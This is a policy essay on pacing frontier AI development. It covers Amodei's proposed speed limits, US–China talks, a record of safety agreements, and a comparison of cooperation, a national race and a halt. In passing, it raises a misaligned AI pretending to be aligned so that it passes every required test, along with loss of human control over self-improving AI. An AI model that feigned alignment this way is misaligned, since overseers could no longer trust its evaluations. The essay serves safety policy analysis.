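In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. For the speed limit, he suggested waiting periods during which a company may not use a new frontier model to make its successors more capable. He wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

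The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic itself will wait only 14. The company may lengthen this period later. It had also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident caused the delay, which had allowed staff to find and fix over 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems.

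Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's argument that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival that kept working at full speed, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead.

The 14-day wait would delay AI development much less than the waits Amodei recommends for everyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would delay that moment by at most 84 days, while the waits Amodei recommends would delay it by at most 360 to 540 days. The actual delays would be shorter, because a company can continue its research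 with the previous model during each wait.

The difference between 14 days and 60 shows how much Anthropic thinks it can commit to when its rivals have promised nothing similar. Neither company has stopped releasing frontier models. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month as Amodei's essay.

### Washington and Beijing

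In late September, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ slightly. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November, while China's State Council called it an AI dialogue and said the exchange would take place "in November".

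On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a summit in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing models before release and keeping them under human control. This would be close to the second level on Amodei's list, but it would not oblige either side to test anything.

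Xi and Trump discussed AI when they met on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for both countries to guard against the technology's risks and keep it always under human control. At the wider summit the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

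Whether the promised exchange took place depends on whether the presidents' own talks count. They discussed AI within the deadline, but accounts of the summit don't describe a session of the dialogue itself, with officials comparing tests or agreeing how the incident channel would work. By contrast, China's Commerce Ministry announced that a new trade board, set up by the two governments after an earlier summit, had held its first meeting on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The article adds that the presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

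Neither the US nor China has given up anything for the dialogue. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected.

### Does cooperation against China help?

The day before those restrictions, EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the United States and eight other governments had agreed to jointly identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. As reported, the pact does not limit how the members' own developers build AI.

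A pact like this can make caution safer for its members. In the stag hunt described earlier, a country had to be two-thirds sure of its rival's restraint before it would hold back too. Reducing the loss from holding back alone lowered that threshold to a half. Secure supply chains could have the same effect. Amodei makes a similar argument for export controls. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to limit China's access to chips and better protect models from theft, so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake.

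The same pact gives China less reason to trust its members. Suppose China had been 70% sure that the United States would hold back, and the pact and the chip restrictions reduced that to 60%. China would then do better by racing, even if it had preferred to cooperate. Amodei's proposal has already drawn this suspicion. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", and that the Global Times called it an attempt to keep China out of global AI governance.

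On balance, the nine-government pact probably hinders wider cooperation in its present form, because its members are asking China to accept a disadvantage and offering nothing in return. The pact could help if they also limited their own developers and let China join on the same terms, or relaxed some restrictions in exchange for inspections. The reported terms don't suggest that they plan to do either.

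### The record so far

| Arrangement | Who signed | What it requires | Who checks | When keeping it was costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Model Forum** | Six American companies | Sharing information about threats and flaws | Nobody outside | Outsiders can't tell |
| **Seoul commitments** | 20 companies, some of them Chinese | A published framework, and no model above the company's own risk thresholds | The companies, though outsiders grade the frameworks | Some frameworks were late or missing, and most lacked clear conditions for a pause |
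| **Joint evaluation of 2025** | OpenAI and Anthropic | One round of tests on public models | Each other | They published unflattering results despite a commercial dispute |
| **Network of safety institutes** | Nine countries and the EU | Joint work on testing methods | The members | It has cost members little so far |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Employee-like access for outsiders | The evaluators, subject to redactions | Anthropic largely delivered; OpenAI has so far given narrower access |
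| **White House Accord** | Six companies and President Trump | Internal controls, outside auditors and board committees | Auditors whom the companies choose | Too early to tell |
| **US–China dialogue** | Both governments | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents | Nobody | The presidents discussed AI, but new chip restrictions went ahead |
| **Nine-government pact** | The United States and eight partners | Protection of technology and supply networks | Not reported | Too early to tell |

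No agreement required the most expensive acts of restraint in 2026, so they aren't in the table. OpenAI stopped training runs and shelved a release, and Anthropic postponed its next model. These decisions show that a leading company can survive a delay of several weeks, which many people had doubted. But a rival can't plan around a pause that may end at any time. The agreements have mostly produced information, and the strongest are so recent that nobody has yet had a powerful reason to break them.

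### The objections to pacing

Trump mainly objects that the United States would lose its lead. Amodei replies that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage, and that chip controls can hold China back in the meantime. His reply is convincing for delays of a few weeks but less so for the year or two he hopes to gain, because the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the American frontier by only about four to seven months. A slowdown that long would need China's participation, unless Chinese developers depend so heavily on American progress that they would slow down too.

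Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Coordination would add little if every company did this whenever it found a problem, but the most cautious companies fall behind when their rivals don't delay too. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, seems more worried than Zuckerberg. He has said it is hard to imagine humanity staying in control of unrestrained self-improvement, according to Punto Informatico.

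Other critics suspect Amodei's motives. Alberto mentions the theory that the September essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market debut, although he prefers to believe Amodei's worries are sincere. The theory fits the choice of 14 days fairly well, but it doesn't explain everything Anthropic has done, since a company that wants a reputation for caution could write essays without letting METR into its offices or postponing a training run.

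Häggström thinks pacing is far too weak. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. After the first essay, he wrote that Amodei wanted to slow down to 50 when the only safe choice was to stop. After the second, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits, and he believes careful developers can make AI safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

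Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this answer incomplete. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, even China. If so, Amodei's real objection is that nobody has arranged one. If not, Amodei needs to argue better that AI can be made safe and explain how Anthropic would find out if it couldn't. Mowshowitz also doubts that risk reports and audits will restrain a company that only wants to appear compliant. He notes, for example, that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps a separate one that it actually uses.

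## When is cooperative development a better choice than a national race or a halt?

Agreements so far have produced more information than restraint, but that favours a national race or a global halt only if one of them would do better, and both have serious problems. Martin, Bullock and Katzke compared the three strategies based on how soon TAI will arrive and how hard alignment will be. Broadly, they favour cooperative development when there is plenty of time, a national race when time is short and alignment is manageable, and a halt when alignment is very hard or TAI is almost here.

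### The comparison

Martin and his co-authors presented their judgements as a coloured chart. The table is based on their written explanation, which is rather vague about the boundaries between the cells.

| Time until TAI | Easy alignment (levels 1–3) | Moderate (levels 4–7) | Very hard (levels 8–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Very short** (about 3 years or less) | Probably a halt | Probably a halt | Halt |
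| **Short** (under 5 years) | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or a halt | Halt |
| **Medium** (5–20 years) | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with stronger institutions, though a national project may still be better at levels 5 and 6 | Halt, especially if TAI is under 10 years away |
| **Long** (over 20 years) | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

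If transformative AI is more than 20 years away, regulators can learn from mistakes, and hospitals and power companies have time to install defences. Martin and his co-authors favour cooperation in this case even if alignment is very hard, because researchers may find a safer way to build AI in the meantime. They also worry that campaigners who demand a halt decades early will use up political support they need later.

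If alignment is easy but TAI is only four years away, the main danger is that other people will soon have obedient AI too, before defences reach most of society. A single national project could keep dangerous systems out of circulation and change course quickly when it found a new threat. If alignment is moderately difficult, a misaligned system may pretend to be aligned, so a company's system could pass every required test and still be dangerous when released. A national project can put as much effort into alignment as it likes without waiting for regulators to decide what to require of everyone, though it may not do so if it is racing.

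If alignment is nearly impossible, it makes no difference who builds TAI first, and the paper calls the competition a "suicide race". The paper also leans towards a halt if timelines are very short, because it expects TAI to invent at least some weapons that are easier to use than to defend against. Even perfectly obedient AI would then be dangerous, since the world would have no time to adapt.

The chart reflects the authors' judgements, not measurements or the output of a model. They assume that all three strategies are feasible in principle and that the reader starts out indifferent between them. They also assume that China might negotiate in good faith, that companies might honestly try to follow safety rules, and that strong evidence of danger might persuade governments to slow down. Someone who thinks a national race would probably cause a war should favour a race in fewer cells than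 the authors do. The authors consider a halt the hardest of the three strategies to get governments to adopt, but the chart doesn't account for that difficulty.

The two axes also stand in for other factors, because the paper expects a longer timeline to mean a slower takeoff, and harder alignment to mean a bigger advantage for attackers. Both links are plausible but may not hold. For example, progress could stall for fifteen years and then resume with one discovery that makes AI superhuman within months. That would count as a medium timeline, where the paper mostly favours cooperation, yet defenders would have no more warning than on a short one.

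### Which strategy is easiest to leave?

Martin and his co-authors treat cooperative development as the default partly because it makes it easiest for governments to change course later. A government that already regulates several developers can gradually tighten its limits until they amount to a halt, or take control of the leading companies and start a national race. But a government that begins with a race gives its rivals a reason to start their own programmes, and those rivals are unlikely to trust a later offer of a truce.

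Leaving a halt is easier, and some proposals for one include a plan to resume. The danger is a "hardware overhang". If factories keep making chips during a five-year halt and the world's computing power doubles every year, developers will have 32 times as much when the halt ends. They could then jump to systems far more capable than any they had studied, whereas a gradual restart would let them learn at each step. The paper describes a switch from a halt to a national race as infeasible.

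Being able to change course is only valuable if people realise in time that they should. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, warns against delaying a pause because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train next. During the delay, chips also keep spreading, and states may start to build secret facilities.

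Cooperative development keeps the option of a halt open only if governments prepare for one while they cooperate, for example by keeping a register of chips. Without that preparation, a halt becomes harder to carry out every year.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher whose proposal Buterin rejected, argues for a race in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists, who could advance military technology by decades within a few years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which American-led forces had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and defeated one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and at least 3,000 tanks.

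He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. Like Shulman, he fears that obedient AI soldiers and police could make a dictatorship permanent. He expects China to compete seriously because it had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and because he thinks American laboratories are so badly protected that China could steal their methods.

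Aschenbrenner calls the idea of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that by the time both governments take superintelligence seriously enough to fear an accident, they will also understand that whoever falls a few months behind may stay behind for good. Each would then be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to do the same. He contrasts this with 1980s arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones would have changed little, but in a world with no warheads a small secret programme could be decisive.

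That comparison partly supports cooperative development. Several developers would keep advanced AI under common rules, so any developer that cheated would face rivals with powerful systems, as in the arms control of the 1980s. A halt looks more like the world without warheads. But this argument works only if a lead of a few months isn't decisive. Aschenbrenner thinks it could be, because a few months might separate human-level AI from something far beyond it during a rapid takeoff. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how fast takeoff will be.

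Aschenbrenner wants a lead large enough to leave time for safety. With a two-year lead, he argues, the democracies could stop for six months in the middle of takeoff to make sure their AI was safe, and still be eighteen months ahead. With a two-month lead, they would have no margin. MIRI's draft treaty estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Aschenbrenner's safety delay would use up all of that lead. The United States would have to get much further ahead before his strategy was safe by his own standard, and trying to is likely to make China race harder.

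Aschenbrenner's plan also ends with an agreement. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs if China accepted rules against the spread of dangerous AI. China would have to trust a promise from a country that was about to be able to disarm it. Fearon thought states find that kind of promise hard to believe, and Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives for a first strike.

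### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, don't want anyone to win the race. They argue that if one state is about to build superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether or not it keeps control of the technology, so they will try to sabotage the project first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrained nuclear powers in the Cold War.

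The sabotage could begin with spying, then move to covert interference, such as bribing an employee to corrupt the training data. If that failed, a state could launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb it. Moving the data centre underground would offer little protection, because insiders and hackers could still get in. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that it would also make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The paper concludes that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, although they have to maintain it. It recommends building data centres far from cities, agreeing on what would provoke an attack, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless site by mistake.

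Hendrycks and colleagues reject a national race because satellites would easily spot an American superintelligence project and China wouldn't wait for it to succeed. They reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger the halt. They don't discuss cooperative development by name, but part of their argument against a halt applies to it too. They expect states to break any agreement that isn't backed by verification and a threat of force.

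A supporter of cooperative development can accept much of this. Those who proposed the strategy admit that it is weak against a state that breaks its promises and races ahead, and fear of sabotage might deter such a state. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want what cooperative development needs: several powers with advanced AI, close tracking of chips, and safeguards that keep dangerous models away from terrorists. But they put much less hope in defensive technology, because they think attackers have a strong advantage in biological weapons and in cyberattacks on infrastructure.

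The main problem with MAIM is that it could start the war it is meant to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which considers deterrence a promising alternative to a race, points out that deterrence risks military escalation and is unlikely to halt progress permanently. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could deter one another only by threatening missile strikes.

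A government could also mistake a harmless foreign AI project for a bid for dominance. If it reviews 20 harmless projects a year and has a 2% chance of misjudging each one, it has a 33% chance of making at least one such mistake that year. Cooperative development keeps more developers at the frontier, so there are more projects to misjudge. Deterrence by sabotage would therefore be safer if it supplemented the inspections that cooperative development calls for rather than replacing them.

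### The case for a halt

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, starts from the claim that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people. Countries would first pass laws to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then create international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states and attempts to cheat. They would work towards transformative AI under human control only after that, once researchers had developed a science of measuring intelligence and designing it safely. Under this plan, something like cooperative development could eventually go ahead, but it would be far too early now.

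Andrea Miotti of ControlAI made a similar case in *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* (Persuasion, June 2026), arguing that the leading companies are making the problem worse by giving AI as much autonomy as possible and removing people from its development. If he is right, the companies that cooperative development would trust with a lead are misusing it.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, which is much more detailed, the United States and China would lead a coalition and enforce the rules together. They would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced chips outside a monitored site. At the speed and utilisation assumed in the earlier inspection example, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

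That limit wouldn't be enough for long if research continued. The draft treaty cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. After one year at that rate, those 16 chips could match the banned run in about 20 months, and after two years in under seven months. MIRI's researchers therefore also want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence, though they say they aren't excited about a ban. They would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had built a record of success over years and broadly agreed on what works, which they think could take decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) restated the proposal in May.

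Their reply to cooperative development's central idea is that defence is a noble aim but not sufficient. They think it overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence would produce at least one catastrophic technology that is too hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may be able to strike while systems are still exposed. They also doubt that early AI could be used to solve alignment, because it might be too weak to solve the problem quickly or too untrustworthy to rely on.

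The backlog of unfixed open-source flaws in 2026 supports their claim about the exposed period. Their claim about undefendable technology is harder to assess because it concerns inventions that don't exist yet. A supporter of cooperative development can reply that governments could allow most technologies and restrict the few they can't defend against. That reply becomes less convincing as AI gets better at inventing new ones.

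The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposes a milder version of a halt, a conditional treaty under which states would stop development only when AI showed agreed signs of danger. Martin and his co-authors suggest signs such as AI being able to copy itself and survive without human help, or to fully automate AI research. Developers could cooperate until then, so this version would require giving up less than MIRI's and is easier to combine with cooperative development. It depends on tests that detect the danger in time, which MIRI doubts anyone has. Anthropic had this problem with its own thresholds.

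### If nobody knows how hard alignment is

A commenter on the original comparison objected that it gives the best strategy for someone who already knows how hard alignment is, whereas governments have to choose when nobody knows. The commenter therefore thought cooperation was right only for someone extremely confident that alignment was easy. An unnecessary halt would delay the benefits of AI, but a mistake about alignment could be permanent.

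Martin largely accepted this point and wrote that a version with full probabilities would probably favour a halt more often. But he considered a halt that only some developers observe the worst outcome if alignment is feasible. Careful developers would stop and lose their lead, others would carry on, and nobody would have built the defences. He added that campaigners are less likely to achieve a halt than either of the other strategies.

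An example with invented numbers shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose there is a 60% chance that alignment is easy, a 30% chance that it is moderate and a 10% chance that it is hard. Under cooperative development, the risk of catastrophe is 5%, 30% and 90% in those cases. The overall risk is

0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.1 × 90% = 21%

The hard case is only 10% likely but contributes 9 of the 21 percentage points of risk, which is why the commenter wouldn't ignore it. Suppose a halt carries a 5% risk if it holds and 35% if it fails. If h is the probability that it holds, its overall risk is 35% − 30% × h, which is below 21% only when h is above about 47%.

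| What changes in the example | Risk under cooperation | The halt is better if its chance of holding is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 47% |
| Hard alignment is 20% likely and easy alignment 50% | 29.5% | 18% |
| Hard alignment is impossible and easy alignment is 70% likely | 12.5% | 75% |
| A failed halt carries a 60% risk | 21% | 71% |
| Restarting AI development after a successful halt carries a separate 10% risk | 21% | 68% |
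| In half of the hard cases, people notice in time and switch from cooperation to a halt that holds | 17% | 61% |

Moving ten percentage points of probability from easy alignment to hard alignment lowers the required chance from 47% to 18%, so people who disagree only a little about alignment can reasonably support different strategies. In the last row, being able to change course in half of the hard cases reduces the risk of cooperation by about four points and makes an immediate halt less attractive by comparison. This advantage disappears if nobody ever notices in time that alignment is hard.

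Whether a halt would hold is also uncertain. One commenter thought it would require governments to police every personal computer. Another compared it to restricting pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that criminals turn into methamphetamine. Someone replied that a society can survive some pseudoephedrine getting through, as it always does, but that a single leak could be fatal if AI helped someone make a bioweapon. The severity of a small leak depends on how many chips it takes to build dangerous AI, and that number falls as methods improve.

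MIRI argues that a halt can work even if some countries refuse to take part. A coalition that controlled the advanced chips, the factories that make them and the large cloud services could detect and deter most attempts to continue AI development. The United States and China would both have to join, and neither has offered to limit its own developers.

### What current forecasts imply

Martin and his co-authors rule out cooperative development if transformative AI is very close, because they think the incentives to race or break an agreement would be too strong. Whether that rules it out today depends on how close transformative AI is, and forecasts differ.

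The shortest timelines come mostly from people who work closely on AI. Reed reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years, so TAI would arrive sooner. MIRI's draft treaty cites a 2025 forecast led by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. The experts' median dates for automated AI research in that forecast ranged from 2028 to 2033. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

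The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a much broader panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among the panel's superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of prediction. Together, the experts' two medians imply very roughly a 40% chance of agreement by 2050.

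| Forecast | Time left at the end of 2026 | What Martin and his co-authors would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Irving: superintelligence in 2–3 years | Under 3 years | Probably a halt, however hard alignment is |
| Lifland's forecast, earliest median: automated AI research in 2028 | 1–2 years | Probably a halt, however hard alignment is |
| Lifland's forecast, latest median: automated AI research in 2033 | 6–7 years | Cooperation if alignment is easy, and usually if it is moderate; a halt if it is very hard |
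| Forecasting Research Institute experts: AGI in 2050, if it comes before 2100 | About 23 years | Cooperation, however hard alignment is |

These forecasts are about different events. The panel's definition requires AI to do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so AI could replace an ordinary remote worker some years before it meets that definition. AI could also automate AI research before it can do all other remote work. The different definitions therefore explain part of the gap between 2028 and 2050, but probably not most of it. The institute has also said that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which is a reason to give the later dates less weight.

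A government shouldn't base its strategy on a single predicted date for TAI, for the same reason that it shouldn't assume alignment is easy. If it sees a 30% chance of TAI within three years and otherwise expects it in the 2050s, its median estimate falls in the long-timeline row, but it would still want protection against the 30% chance. It may not get to correct its mistake if it wrongly assumes it has 20 years, whereas preparing for a short timeline and getting a long one would waste some money and goodwill.

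### Should the table or the strategy give way?

If TAI is two years away, cooperative development in its full form probably can't work, so the decision to exclude it is right in that case. Covid-19 vaccines took nearly two years to reach half the world, and no AI agreement yet includes a verified limit on development.

That doesn't mean another strategy would work. Aschenbrenner's race needs a lead of about two years to be safe, and the United States seems to have a lead of months. A halt needs chip registers and trained inspectors, which governments would have to create almost from scratch. The paper assumes that every strategy is feasible in principle, so it leaves out what anyone could set up before TAI arrives, which is the most important question when time is short.

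The best strategy in the table can also change just because time passes. If TAI arrives at the end of 2030, it was six years away when Martin and his co-authors published their comparison and will be four years away at the end of 2026. With easy alignment, the best strategy would have changed over that period from cooperation to a national race, even if nobody had learned anything new. A rival who foresaw this would have a reason to prepare for the race early, and an agreement that both sides expected to end five years before TAI would be difficult to start. Governments that want cooperation to last have to commit to it beyond the point where the table favors a race.

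The timeline isn't entirely outside their control either. In July 2026, six authors, including Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen, proposed slowing the development of superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen as saying that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". A slowdown of that length, begun before TAI, would move the world from the top of the table to the medium row, where cooperative development becomes possible again. Limited slowdowns like this fall between the authors' strategies because they delay the most dangerous work without halting everything.

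On a very short timeline, an attempt to gain time should replace the original plan of using a brief lead to protect the whole of society. Cooperation can still contribute in those years, contrary to what the table implies. Chip registers, incident reports and outside evaluators are useful both to people who want a long halt and to people who want regulated development. MIRI's staged version of its treaty also begins with transparency and building confidence. The two groups would disagree later, over how much evidence of safety was enough to let developers continue.

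A slowdown still requires someone to accept the disadvantage of going first. Irving thinks governments should slow the race now, but says the heads of AI companies are interested only in steps they wouldn't have to take alone. If governments don't arrange joint steps, the companies will probably keep racing with a lead too short to build most of the defences.
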